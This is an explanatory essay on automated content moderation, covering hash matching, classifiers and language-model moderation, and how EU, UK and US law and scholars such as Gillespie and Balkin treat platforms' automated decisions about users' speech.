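# Automated Content Moderation and the Law of Online Speech

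## Automated moderation tools and online speech law

Content moderation is what an online platform does to detect, remove, demote, label or otherwise restrict its users' posts and accounts. On early internet bulletin boards, administrators from the community did this by hand. When there was too much spam to handle manually, some users tried automatic filters. In 1993, one such filter accidentally ran out of control on Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups, as Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach recount in *Algorithmic content moderation*. Today's large platforms could not operate without such software. Users upload hundreds of hours of video to YouTube every minute, by YouTube's count, and programs are the first to check all of it.

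For a long time, the law of online speech dealt mostly with whether companies were legally liable for what their users posted. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 and the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act (OSA) of 2023 also regulate what platforms look for, how they explain their decisions and how they manage risks across the whole service. Legislators and judges use concepts such as illegality, intent and proportionality, while moderation software calculates similarity and probability. Much of the dispute over these laws is about how far a probability can substitute for a legal judgment.

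### One video through the pipeline

A user in Belgium might upload a two-minute YouTube clip that shows footage of an armed group's parade, taken from a propaganda film, with her own voice-over mocking the group.

According to YouTube, machines scan a video for possible breaches of its rules, the Community Guidelines, as soon as a user tries to publish it. They also use hash matching, which compares the upload with digital fingerprints of videos the company has already removed. If the upload matches a removed video, the software can block it at once and record the same removal reason as for the original.

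Suppose it finds no match. A classifier, a machine-learning model that scores how likely a post is to belong to a category, now gives the clip 0.83 for "promotes terrorism". The effect of that score depends on the platform's thresholds, the scores above which the system acts, and platforms often set several. Gorwa and colleagues, drawing on Facebook's statements from 2018, report that its counter-terrorism classifier put high-scoring posts near the front of the queue for specialist reviewers and removed a post without review only when its score was very high. With thresholds of 0.60 for review and 0.95 for removal, the Belgian clip goes to a person. If the company lowers the removal threshold to 0.80, the system removes the clip automatically, though neither the clip nor the rule has changed. Companies do change these thresholds. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced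 that his company's filters would need "much higher confidence" before taking content down (quoted in Kayyali 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*).

A viewer may also report the clip. At YouTube, a trained reviewer looks at what users flag, whereas Meta's software acts on some reports directly. The YouTube reviewer can leave up material with an educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purpose, and this exception is the Belgian user's best hope of keeping the clip online.

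Removal is only one possible outcome of moderation. YouTube can restrict a video to signed-in adults, or put it behind a warning and switch off comments, sharing and recommendations. Other systems demote a post so fewer people see it, or cover it with a warning screen. A removal can also count against the account. YouTube issues a warning for the first breach and strikes for later ones, and terminates a channel that receives three strikes within 90 days.

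The user then receives an email that names the policy or law behind the decision. If she appeals, a person reviews the case and upholds or reverses the result. Because she lives in the EU, she may also take the dispute to an independent body outside the courts, such as the Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin. In October 2025, the centre complained that platforms were not cooperating enough (Dawn, *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*, 2025).

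In the third quarter of 2025, YouTube removed about 12.14 million videos, and automated systems had flagged 11.89 million of them, or 98%, according to The Business Standard's *Countries with the highest YouTube video removals*. Flagging a video and deciding whether to remove it are separate steps, so these figures don't show how often a person made the decision. YouTube says that in most cases its systems only pass content to a reviewer.

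### Three kinds of tool

Hash matching recognises copies by computing a short string of data, the hash, from a file and looking it up in a list of hashes of known items. Platforms use perceptual hashes, which record features that a person would notice, such as the corners in an image or the frequencies in a piece of music, so that similar files get similar hashes. The cryptographic hashes that protect software downloads are unsuitable because changing the colour of one pixel yields a completely different string. To compare two perceptual hashes, the program counts the bits that differ. If a hash has 256 bits and the platform accepts up to 30 mismatches, a copy with a new watermark that alters 12 bits still matches, while an unrelated photograph, which would typically differ in about half the bits, does not.

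Hash matching works at large scale. After a gunman broadcast his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, users tried to upload the video to Facebook at least 1.5 million times within 24 hours. Gorwa and colleagues report that Facebook blocked about 1.2 million of those attempts before the video appeared, with the help of hashes of about 800 altered versions, but the other 300,000 got through. People try to evade matching by adding borders or random noise, or by shifting the pitch of the sound. *Common Automation Models*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, says that the more a copy differs from the original, the harder it is to match confidently.

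A matching system cannot recognise new material or identify the purpose of a copy. The same fingerprint matches a propaganda film and a news report that shows it. YouTube's Content ID lets copyright holders submit their works and then block matching uploads or take a share of the advertising revenue. It can find a song inside a parody but cannot settle whether copyright law permits the parody. Matching can, however, spread a human judgment that no program could make from the file alone. The pixels of an intimate photograph do not show that its subject objects to its publication, but once she has objected and someone has added the photograph's hash to a shared list, every participating platform can block it. The British regulator Ofcom recommends such lists for intimate images and names StopNCII as the market leader.

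Classifiers can score posts that nobody has seen before. Human reviewers label a large set of examples, for instance as "hate speech" or "not hate speech", and a training program adjusts the model until its scores fit the labels. This is a great improvement on earlier lists of banned words, which could flag "association" because of its opening letters. But the model learns which features went together with a label in its training data, so it reproduces any gaps or imbalances in that data. Reclaimed slurs remain difficult because whether a word is an insult or a sign of membership depends on the speaker. War footage is also difficult. In 2017, YouTube's automated systems removed thousands of videos that activists had uploaded to document atrocities in Syria. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*, a company page from 2022, similarly stated that software did well with repeated violations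 and obviously graphic content, while reviewers tended to do better where it was unclear how a rule applied.

The newest approach uses a large language model, which has learned to interpret and produce language from vast quantities of text. The platform gives the model a post and a rule written in ordinary words, and the model judges whether the rule covers the post, with an explanation if the platform wants one. Staff can change the rule by editing its text, whereas a classifier would need newly labelled examples. The model can consider the Belgian user's mocking commentary if the platform supplies the transcript along with the images. It cannot consider information it does not receive, such as the speaker's identity or an event in her town that morning. It also misinterprets some posts. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues,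 writing as co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, name sarcasm, humour and coded language as continuing weaknesses.

Meta has gone furthest in public with this change. In early 2025 it was using language models for a second opinion before some removals. By that May it also used them to clear posts that almost certainly broke no rule, according to the American public radio station WYSU (2025). In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that more advanced systems would take over much of its enforcement from outside contractors over the next few years. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the tools being tested are built on language models. In early tests they caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They cover languages spoken by 98% of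 people online, whereas previous coverage was about 80 languages. People still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that language models had already replaced half of all requests for human review, and that Meta wanted them to handle 90% for certain types of content by the end of 2026.

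Platforms still use the older tools alongside the new ones. YouTube says it uses hashes, machine-learning models that learn from past reviews, and human reviewers. For the other platforms, the best public record is their filings under the DSA, which show whether software found or decided a case but have no field for the kind of software. These filings are also unreliable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined eight platforms' filings for the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none as fully automated, although Meta's summary reports describe extensive automation. X marked nearly all its decisions as manual, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X acted on the posts the day they appeared.

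### Illegal content and breaches of the terms

A platform can act against a post because it breaks a law, such as a ban on incitement to violence, or because it breaks the platform's terms of service, the contract that each user accepts. These terms may forbid nudity, spam or insults that are legal. Some posts break both the law and the terms, but others break only one. The Belgian clip, for example, might fall under YouTube's rule on terrorist propaganda and still be lawful criticism in Belgium.

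Whether a post breaks a company's terms or a country's law determines who writes the rule and where it applies. A company writes and interprets its own terms and can apply them worldwide. YouTube, for example, designs its Community Guidelines to be enforced globally and reports removals under local law separately. Whether a post is illegal depends on a particular country's legislature and courts, and platforms usually geoblock illegal posts, hiding them only in that country.

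Platforms base most moderation decisions on their terms of service. In the EU, a platform must send the affected user a statement of reasons for each restriction and file a copy in a public database. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3.8 billion statements for a six-month period in 2026, 43% of them for fully automated decisions. The most common category was "other" violations of the provider's terms. The total is a poor measure of speech moderation, however, because Maynard, in *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*, found that Google Shopping files the large majority of statements, almost all of them about product listings.

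The same pattern is stronger on social media. Trujillo and colleagues counted 630 million statements from the eight platforms in the second half of 2025. Of these, 99.90% of Facebook's statements and 99.96% of TikTok's covered actions the company took on its own initiative under its terms. Only about 186,000 of Facebook's roughly 184 million statements followed a notice of illegal content from an ordinary user or organisation.

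These percentages show the ground each company chose to cite and do not establish that the posts were lawful. When content breaks both the law and their own rules, LinkedIn and Pinterest record it as a breach of the rules. Snapchat, the only one of the eight to mark this overlap systematically, found illegal content in 28.9% of its decisions under its terms. X files statements only for illegal content that somebody has reported, so its entries cannot be compared with the others. Still, companies have good reason to prefer their own terms, because they can then remove a post without working out which country's criminal law applies. As a result, laws against illegal speech take effect largely through rules that private companies have written.

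### Four kinds of legal demand

The oldest kind of legal demand on platforms makes them share responsibility for illegal content only if they learn of a particular item and do not remove it promptly. This rewards quick responses to complaints, but it also gives cautious companies an incentive to remove lawful posts, since the legal risk comes from leaving posts up.

A duty to detect or remove goes further, because it requires the platform to look for certain content or to delete it within a fixed time. Short deadlines can have the same effect as an order to automate. Gorwa and colleagues argue that Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 had this effect, because its takedown deadlines were so tight that only automated detection could meet them at scale.

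Procedural duties concern how a decision is made and apply whether or not the result is right. They cover complaint channels, the reasons given to users, appeals and published statistics. Risk management duties apply to the service as a whole rather than to individual posts. A company must study how its design and recommendation system spread harm, and then reduce that harm. Wrongly deleting one video does not by itself breach these duties, but a system that keeps deleting videos of the same kind may.

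The EU uses all four. The DSA keeps the hosting exemption, under which a host is not liable for users' illegal content if it does not know of it, or if it acts quickly once it does. The DSA also forbids member states to impose a general monitoring obligation, a duty to watch everything users post. Narrower duties to remove content come from separate laws, such as the EU's regulation on terrorist content. The DSA's procedural rules are the most detailed anywhere and include the statements of reasons, a right to complain, and regular reports. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains that these reports must cover the accuracy and error rate of automated tools. Very large online platforms, which the Commission designates from those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess their systemic risks every year, including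 the spread of illegal content and harm to free expression, take measures against them, and pay for an independent audit.

The OSA prioritises risk assessment and detection. More than 100,000 services fall under it, according to Digital Watch's *UK's Ofcom prioritises child protection and AI moderation under Online Safety Act*. Each must assess how likely its users are to encounter illegal content, and services that children use must do the same for content harmful to children. Ofcom, the regulator, recommends measures in codes of practice, which increasingly specify the technology to use. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) of 16 November recommends hash matching for terrorism content and, for certain services, software that detects previously unidentified images of child sexual abuse. Both measures must still pass through Parliament. Ofcom will consult in spring 2027 on automated detection of a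 broader range of harms. The Act also contains a stronger power, to order a service to use accredited technology against terrorism and child abuse content, but Ofcom (2023), in an implementation plan it has since updated, explains that ministers must first approve minimum standards of accuracy.

In the United States, the First Amendment prevents government from imposing most such duties but leaves private companies free to moderate. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choices about what to show can themselves be protected expression. Section 230, a federal statute of 1996, says that a service is not to be treated as the publisher of what its users post. Unlike the European exemption, this protection generally still applies after a complaint, so a platform that knows of a defamatory post and leaves it up can rely on it. Section 230 does not cover federal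 crimes or copyright, and a separate statute requires hosts to remove works that infringe copyright when notified. Texas tried to impose monitoring and filtering duties, but a July 2026 ruling, which Calvert (2026) welcomes in *A Win for Social Media Platforms in Texas*, blocks their enforcement. Section 230 has also lost some force in practice. In August 2026, a federal appeals court held that Meta could not immediately appeal a trial judge's refusal to grant it the statute's protection, and Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, expects longer and costlier lawsuits to follow.

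The mix of law and company rules varies elsewhere. Platforms submit reports under Singapore's Code of Practice, which lists categories of harmful content. In its report, published by the regulator IMDA, YouTube largely answers that its global Community Guidelines already cover those categories. Some governments demand much more than a company's own rules would. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) count over 27 million posts and other items that Facebook and Instagram restricted under local law in the second half of 2025, none of which broke Meta's own standards. A few countries legally require Meta to make such restrictions automatically and at scale. The total fell from over 35 million in the previous half-year, mainly because automated geoblocks in Indonesia declined slightly.

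## Moderation as governance and the argument about scale

Because companies decide most moderation cases under rules they wrote themselves, many scholars describe moderation as a form of governance. Like a government, a large platform makes rules, looks for people who break them, hears disputes and imposes penalties. *Expanding the debate about content moderation* (Gillespie, Aufderheide et al., 2020) defines moderation to include the rules, workers, technology and appeals as well as the removal of posts. The term "content moderation" dates from small bulletin boards, and *Platform Governance* (Langvardt, 2024) calls it "quite a bland way" to describe so much power.

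The comparison has limits, because a state can imprison people, while a platform can only restrict their posts and accounts, and users who dislike its rules may leave. But losing an account can do serious harm. Sarah Myers West, a co-author of the 2020 article, studied users whose accounts had been suspended. Some had lost contact with distant relatives, and disabled users feared that nobody would know if their health got worse. Artists had lost the followers who bought their work. Platforms also concentrate powers that democracies divide. Aram Sinnreich, another co-author, points out that a single private company writes the rules, applies them and judges the disputes.

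The word "governance" suits moderation by YouTube or Facebook because these companies set limits on what a large part of the public can say and see. A café owner's dress code is not called governance, though it also sets rules, because it affects far fewer people.

### The claim to be neutral

Tarleton Gillespie, a communication scholar at Microsoft Research and first author on the 2020 article, began his criticism of the industry with the word "platform". In "The politics of platforms" (2010), he argued that companies such as YouTube had adopted the word because it appealed to several audiences at once. *The Platform Metaphor, Revisited* (2017) restates his argument that the word let companies promise users an open place to speak, advertisers a space beside popular content, and regulators an impartial conduit.

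Gillespie thinks that calling social media services "platforms" makes several of their features easy to overlook, along with the companies' responsibility for their effects on the public. An ordinary platform is flat, and nobody holds a railway platform responsible for what passengers do on it. Social media companies, however, sort and rank what people see. Their services contain many communities, some hostile to one another, and thousands of people work to keep them running.

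Gillespie (2018), in *Custodians of the Internet*, goes further and makes moderation essential to the definition of a platform. A platform hosts and organises content that it mostly did not commission, processes data for advertising and profit, and moderates what users do. Techdirt's *Moderation Is The Commodity*, an extract from the book, argues that a website without rules would soon fill with hate and pornography and lose its users, so moderation is a large part of what platform companies offer. Friendster, an early social network, repeatedly deleted the profile of Tila Tequila, one of the first online celebrities. After the fifth deletion she moved to its rival MySpace and took 40,000 followers with her.

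This claim is partly a definition, which cannot be refuted, and partly a prediction about unmoderated sites, which is plausible but supported by only a few anecdotes. Either way, if companies constantly choose what to allow, they cannot disclaim legal responsibility on the ground that they merely carry other people's words.

Gillespie's best example of a hidden choice involves Nick Ut's photograph *The Terror of War* (1972), which shows children fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, among them a naked and badly burned girl, Kim Phuc. In 2016 the Norwegian journalist Tom Egeland used it in a post about photographs that had changed the history of warfare. Facebook deleted the post and suspended him twice when he reposted the picture and criticised the decision. It also deleted the picture from the page of the newspaper Aftenposten and from the posts of many other Norwegians, including the prime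 minister. After more than a week and heavy criticism worldwide, Facebook restored the picture and called the removal a mistake.

According to Gillespie, a paid human reviewer almost certainly made the decision to remove the picture, and made it correctly under Facebook's policy, though much of the press treated the removal as thoughtless or even automatic. Reuters later reported that Facebook's trainers had used this picture as an example of what to remove, because it showed a naked child in distress, photographed without her consent. Newspaper editors had also argued over the picture in 1972, and an Associated Press editor at first rejected it. Facebook had therefore considered a hard question and answered it in private, for every country at once. In an audit comparing reviewers' decisions with company policy, the deletion of Egeland's post would have counted as correct.

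Gillespie concludes from cases like this that "there is no position of impartiality". In one sense he is right, since every rule about pictures of naked children puts some values ahead of others. But moderation can still be more or less partial. A company can publish its rule, apply it equally to newspapers and private users, and refuse exceptions to its business partners. A law can require this kind of impartiality without assuming that any rule is neutral.

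### Platforms, states and speakers

Klonick (2018), in *The New Governors*, reached a similar view of platforms from American law. She studied how Facebook, Twitter and YouTube had built their moderation systems, and found that the companies regularly revised detailed rules and trained people to apply them, much as officials apply a legal code, but had little direct accountability to users. Gillespie pays more attention than Klonick to what is lost between the staff who write a policy, the contractors who apply it in seconds and the users who complain.

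Balkin (2018), in *Free Speech Is a Triangle*, gives the state a much larger role. He puts states and the European Union at one corner, the companies that run the internet's infrastructure at another, and speakers of all kinds at the third. States can threaten speakers with fines or prison, which he calls old-school regulation, or put pressure on the companies that carry their speech, which he calls new-school regulation. The companies also govern users through their own rules.

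New-school regulation leads to collateral censorship, in which the state targets one party to control another's speech. Balkin explains why this is worse for users than for journalists. A newspaper sued over its reporter's article has an interest in defending the article, but a platform has little interest in defending one user among millions. The platform loses almost nothing if she leaves, while repeated liability could seriously damage its business, so it will remove too much speech.

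Balkin also compares filtering with prior restraint, a rule that stops people from speaking until an official gives permission. Under such a rule, delay favours the censor, because the speech stays blocked until the official decides. He concedes that removal by a platform is technically different. Software that scans uploads, such as the system that checked the Belgian user's clip, comes closest to prior restraint because it can block a video before anyone has seen it, whereas a post that a reviewer deletes a week later has already had some readers.

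Robert Gorwa, a political scientist, also draws a triangle, but its corners are the organisations that struggle over the rules. In his contribution to Gillespie and colleagues, these are firms and their associations, governments, and civil society, which includes journalists and researchers. His questions are about power. He asks whether a government can change a company's rules because its market is large or because its regulators are competent, how platform companies lobby, and what poorer countries can do when the United States and the EU largely shape the process. Neither Klonick's study of the companies nor Balkin's theory of free speech was designed to answer these questions.

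Balkin and Gillespie also favour different remedies. Balkin wants social media companies to owe their users due process and fiduciary duties, as a doctor has a duty not to use a patient's secrets against him. He distrusts laws that make companies filter. Gillespie wants companies to share both the work and the judgment of moderation with the public. He also wants to reform Section 230, the American immunity statute. In *How Social Networks Set the Limits of What We Can Say Online*, he writes that it gave the industry an enormous gift and asked for nothing in return. A law that made immunity conditional on active moderation might appeal to Gillespie and alarm Balkin. A reviewer of Gillespie's book for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, shares Balkin's concern and finds private bias much less worrying than governments that pass censorship demands through private moderators.

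Outsiders often cannot tell which kind of power was at work, which is a problem for both camps. If YouTube deletes the Belgian clip under its own rule on terrorist propaganda, the user receives the same email whether the company acted on its own values or wrote the rule broadly to avoid trouble with governments.

### Gillespie's argument against automating

Companies usually defend automation by pointing to the number of posts. In his 2020 article *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale*, Gillespie observes that people treat the size of Facebook and YouTube as the reason AI is desirable, "even inevitable". He disputes this reasoning, and his 2018 book *Custodians of the Internet* sets out grounds for his argument.

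1. A very large platform differs from a small one in kind, because its moderators can no longer deal with posts and users individually.
2. Software can process more posts, but it cannot bring back the shared history and open discussion through which small communities settled disputes.
3. An accuracy figure gives a rate of error and leaves out who suffers the errors.
4. Many disputes over speech have no right answer outside a particular community or country that has debated them, so a single system that decides them everywhere imposes one answer.
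5. Platforms are large because companies chose to grow, so their size does not make automation unavoidable.

Therefore, even if software could moderate effectively, it is not clear that companies should use it to do so.

The first four premises describe harms, and the fifth is that companies have a choice about imposing them. None shows that the harms outweigh the benefits, so Gillespie deliberately concludes only that the case for automation is incomplete.

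Gillespie had made a stronger claim in his book. *The Scale Is Just Unfathomable* (Gillespie, 2018), an extract from it, argues that judgments of value and offence "should not be automated, and perhaps cannot be". The suggestion that they cannot be automated has become harder to defend. Language models now read a rule and a post together, and in Meta's early tests on sexual solicitation they outperformed review teams. AEI's *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation* describes the models as having become good at classifying human expression faster than its author expected, and then considers how good they need to be. Gillespie's 2020 argument survives this progress because it already assumes that automation could work, but he must then explain what would be wrong with a system that did.

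### Scale and size

The size of a platform's moderation problem can be counted. In 2014 Del Harvey, then Twitter's head of trust and safety, said that a one-in-a-million chance happened 500 times a day at Twitter. She calculated that if 99.999% of tweets were harmless, about 150,000 a month were not. A company could in principle handle this volume by hiring more people or buying more computers.

Moderating a large platform differs in kind from moderating a small forum. Gillespie borrows a comparison from the computer scientist Paul Dourish, for whom an arm is a different object from a cell, not just a large number of cells. Members of an early forum knew the person who ran it, remembered one another's past behaviour and could argue over a hard case together. A platform with a billion users contains communities with incompatible values, and its staff see the same kinds of post so often that,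 as a Facebook manager told Gillespie, no case seems unique any more. Complaints change form too, since a user who thinks "Ugh! That's terrible!" must choose a category from a menu, and the reviewer receives that category and a time code.

This argument is persuasive as a description of large platforms but weaker as an objection to software. In Gillespie's own account of human review, contract workers often have a few seconds for each complaint, usually see the post without its context, and have supervisors who measure their speed. Whatever platforms lost as they grew, they lost before they adopted classifiers. The relevant comparison for the Belgian clip is therefore between a model and a hurried contractor, and a model that receives the transcript may detect the user's mockery when the contractor does not.

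Human reviewers are also inconsistent. Two of them may reach opposite decisions on identical posts, which is unfair to one of the users, and a single model can avoid much of that. But thousands of tired reviewers make scattered mistakes, some of which cancel out across a debate, whereas a model that misunderstands a dialect word may remove every post that uses it in that sense on the same day. Engineers can correct a model faster than managers can retrain a workforce, provided somebody finds the mistake. So the second premise supports close supervision of automated systems more than it supports a preference for human reviewers.

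### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Wright (2022), in *Automated Platform Governance Through Visibility and Scale*, observes that much research treats moderation as a series of decisions and judges algorithms by how accurately they decide. Gillespie reports, for example, that the makers of the best nudity detector of the time said it found 94% of nude images and wrongly flagged 5% of the others.

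If a platform runs this detector on a million images without nudity, it will wrongly flag 50,000 of them at the published error rate of 5%. Suppose 100,000 of the images show people with dark skin. The errors might be spread evenly, or the detector might wrongly flag 32% of the images of dark-skinned people (32,000) and only 2% of the rest (18,000). The overall error rate is 5% in both cases. Gillespie calls errors of the first sort idiosyncratic and errors of the second sort systemic. He argues that a wrongly flagged baby photo is a nuisance for one family, while a detector that treats black skin differently raises a public question about equality.

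Software does make systemic errors in both directions. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) describes commercial hate-speech tools that block harmless posts about some groups and let through attacks on others. But a company can measure the error rate for each group. This may even be easier for software than for human moderators, since engineers can run a model on the same test posts as often as they like. Premise 3 is thus mainly a demand for better figures, and a company could answer much of it by publishing them.

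Gorwa and colleagues raise fairness as one of three worries about automated moderation, and one of their examples shows how much fairness depends on spending. After a major public controversy, Facebook improved its hate-speech classifiers for Burmese, and removals that began with an automated flag rose by 39% in six months. Nothing about the language had prevented Facebook from doing this earlier. Users in countries that attract less attention may wait longer for a working classifier.

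Better measurement still depends on correct labels. Udupa, Maronikolakis and Wisiorek (2023), in *Ethical scaling for content moderation*, describe how ambiguous and complex labelling was in AI4Dignity, a collaborative project to code examples of extreme speech. They conclude that existing machine-learning methods had severe limitations and could not keep pace with hateful language. Their evidence predates the models that platforms now use, so it is of little use for estimating present error rates, but the problem with labels remains. If informed people disagree about whether a sentence is hateful, a model that always matches the majority scores perfectly even though its decisions reflect only one side of the disagreement.

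### Contested values

In his fourth premise, Gillespie writes that there is often "no right answer" about what to allow except in relation to particular people, communities or nations that have debated the matter. Companies cannot just adopt the values of "their users", because they hear mainly from those who complain. When he wrote, the employees of most platforms were overwhelmingly white, male, educated and liberal or libertarian, and Gillespie thought that they carried American assumptions about free speech into countries where the First Amendment does not apply.

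Sinnreich applies the point to algorithms. American copyright law allows "fair use" of a work, and whether a use is fair depends on its context. In 1964 Justice Potter Stewart declined to define obscenity and said he knew it when he saw it. Sinnreich concludes that legislators and judges deliberately left such standards to human judgment. He expects that if algorithms take over these decisions, people will gradually accept the algorithms' categories as the meaning of the terms.

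This may be too pessimistic, and it proves less than it seems to. Some questions are settled nearly everywhere, such as whether anyone may publish images of child sexual abuse. Courts also impose a single answer on people who disagree. Citizens generally accept this because an elected body made the law, the judge gives reasons in public and a higher court can reverse the decision. It is hard to see why a single answer from a machine is worse than a single answer from a company's policy department, which already set the rules when a human reviewer deleted Egeland's photograph.

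Gorwa and colleagues worry that automation makes moderation decisions harder to understand and audit, and that it hides their political character again just as journalists and campaigners had begun to expose it. A policy department writes its rules down, and somebody may leak or criticise them. In an automated system, part of the policy lies in the labels and thresholds, which a company can change without changing any published rule.

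The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which Facebook, Google, Twitter and Microsoft set up, raises the same concern. Its members share a database of hashes of terrorist material. Gillespie and colleagues note that a single member can add an item, even if the others define terrorism differently. A contested judgment by one company's staff can then appear on another service as a technical match. Gorwa and colleagues call the database secretive, so an outside critic would struggle to find the item, let alone dispute it.

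These problems can arise without a bad classifier, and Gorwa and colleagues say that even "well optimized" systems could make matters worse. Their view is close to Gillespie's, but they differ from him on whether platforms need automation. The Christchurch video convinced them that platforms now need automated systems to meet public expectations of safety. They also distinguish matching from prediction, and they expect the risk to users' free expression to vary considerably with how a company uses each tool. The Christchurch hashes spread a judgment that hardly anyone contested, but a hate-speech classifier can't rely on such agreement.

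Udupa and colleagues propose a remedy they call ethical scaling. They want companies to revise their moderation through a transparent, replicable process that includes the affected communities and treats countries equally. Companies would also have to address algorithms that amplify divisive posts and the way they divide their moderation budgets. The proposal has the merit of treating the disagreement as political and giving people a way to take part in it. It doesn't settle who speaks for a divided community or what a company should do when two communities with equal claims want opposite rules, questions that representative government also struggles with.

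### Whether some platforms are too large

In the most radical part of his argument, Gillespie raises the possibility that a platform is too big if its company cannot moderate it well without automation and automated moderation has the drawbacks he describes. Companies pursue size, advertisers pay for it and competition authorities allow it, though most discussions of moderation treat it as a given.

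Smaller platforms do not necessarily moderate better. Ysabel Gerrard, also writing in Gillespie and colleagues, describes Fling, a 2014 app that let people send pictures to strangers. Men used it to send pornographic images to women. The company employed a full-time team to stop them, but Apple removed the app from its store and Fling never recovered. Another app, Secret, was for a time the most downloaded in eight countries, but its founder closed it because his staff could not control what users did. Both failed because they grew faster than their staff could handle, which supports Gillespie's view that growth is the problem. The two cases also suggest that, among a thousand small services, many would have no competent moderators.

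Splitting platforms into smaller companies would not guarantee a variety of rules either. Small platforms often outsource moderation to the same few contractors, which use the same software and teams for all their clients. Apps must also meet Apple's App Store standards. Gillespie himself warns that being excluded from many such services at once is closer to censorship than a ban from Twitter alone. A law with expensive duties may also favour the largest companies, since they can best afford to comply.

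Smaller services would, however, limit the damage from bad moderation decisions. If a company with two million users wrongly removes a photograph, most of the public can still see it elsewhere, whereas the same mistake at Facebook affects more than a billion people. The case for smaller platforms depends on this benefit, because there is little evidence that they would make better decisions.

### The costs of human review

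The strongest reasons for automation concern the people who would otherwise do the work and the harm that occurs while they do it. Reviewers look at beheadings, abuse and cruelty for hours each day, often for low pay, and Gillespie himself describes them as traumatised. Software can spare them some of it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, points out that the people who label examples to train the models face similar harm. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) reports that many of the workers who helped to train the models, often suffering for it, may now lose their jobs to them. Still, one labelled image may save many later reviewers from seeing others like it, so total exposure should fall even if it does not end. Hash matching reduces exposure the most, because one person's decision covers every later copy.

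Speed matters as well, because large platforms let users publish first and look for violations afterwards, so a video of a murder stays online until somebody notices it. No plausible number of reviewers could have stopped the Christchurch uploads that Facebook's software blocked. Gillespie does not propose leaving such material up, and his book opens with the premise that platforms have to moderate. But a critic who rejects software for urgent and uncontroversial cases must say what would replace it, and his argument offers no replacement. His argument applies much better to satire, war reporting and disputed insults, where a day's delay does less harm and misjudging the meaning is a more serious mistake.

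### Automation as a permanent condition

In April 2020, when the pandemic had reduced the number of human reviewers at work, York and McSherry (2020) set out EFF's conditions for the software that took over in *Automated Moderation Must be Temporary, Transparent and Easily Appealable*. In July 2026, they dropped the condition that automation be temporary. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) call automation a permanent feature of how platforms govern speech and say the remaining question is under what conditions companies should use it. They still regard over-removal and discrimination as predictable results of automating complex judgments about language and culture, though they allow that better models might eventually reduce both.

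The forecast that companies will continue automated moderation is hard to dispute, but it is an incomplete reply to Gillespie because it does not show that they should. It does change how his argument can be used. A legislator in 2026 who cannot remove the software can still treat his premises as a list of harms that the conditions on its use ought to address.

EFF's second article makes eight recommendations. Software should help human moderators, not replace them, and people should decide appeals promptly. Companies should disclose when they use automation and audit it regularly for bias, especially in conflict zones and in languages with little training data. Lawmakers should not require automated moderation, either explicitly or in effect. Much of current practice conflicts with these recommendations, including Meta's plans for human review and Ofcom's codes of practice in Britain.

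The recommendations are also in tension with each other. If software only flags and sorts posts while people make the decisions, reviewers will still see much of the material from which EFF hopes to protect them. A sensible compromise, which the recommendations do not include, would let software act alone on known abuse images, which are very harmful to review and rarely ambiguous, and leave disputed speech to people.

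Participants in this debate generally accept some error. EFF quotes Rachel Griffin's 2023 statement that perfectly accurate moderation is "intrinsically impossible", and the legal scholar Evelyn Douek has argued that regulators should therefore manage error across the whole system. In *Social Media When Elections Are Close*, McSherry (2026) agrees that perfection is out of reach at this scale but insists that powerful platforms get at least reasonably close, a standard that a court or regulator would eventually have to define.

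### Questions for a legal standard

The scholarship leads to six questions for any law that regulates automated moderation.

1. **Whose rule does the software apply?** Companies remove most posts under their own terms, so a law that deals only with illegal content leaves most of their governing untouched. A law that covers the terms as well must say how much freedom a private company keeps to choose its values.
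2. **When does a private removal count as an act of the state?** If a short deadline or the threat of a fine leads a company to filter lawful posts, Balkin's account makes the legislature partly responsible. A standard that examines only the company's conduct will miss this.
3. **What counts as an error, and for whom?** Facebook's reviewers applied its policy correctly to *The Terror of War*. A legal test must choose whether to compare decisions with the company's rule, with the law or with the view of some independent person, and whether to require separate figures for each language and group.
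4. **Who bears the delay?** While an appeal is pending, either the post stays up and may do harm, or it stays down and the speaker waits. The choice matters most for elections and other events that are over within days.
5. **Which public may settle a contested value?** A national legislature can answer for its own country. A global classifier has to apply that answer locally, ignore it or extend it to people who had no vote.
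6. **May size excuse failure?** A legislature can accept more mistakes from a company because it handles billions of posts, or it can require the company to change its service until it meets the ordinary standard. If the law sets the same costly duties for everyone, small services may close and leave more speech in the hands of the largest.

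## Judging whether a post is illegal

A law that judges moderation by the criminal code depends on someone deciding which posts are crimes. The 0.83 that the Belgian user's clip received for "promotes terrorism" measures how closely the clip resembles videos that reviewers put in that category, not whether posting it was a crime. A court that convicts someone of a speech offence finds that she did what the statute describes, that she had the state of mind it requires, and that no defence excuses her.

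### Elements, defences and evidence

The elements of an offence are the facts that a prosecutor must prove. Most offences combine an act with a mental element, such as intention or knowledge, and a conviction requires every element. A moderator should therefore be less sure that a post satisfies all the elements than that it satisfies any one of them. If she is 90% sure of each of three elements, and her doubts are unrelated, she should be only 73% sure that the post satisfies all three.

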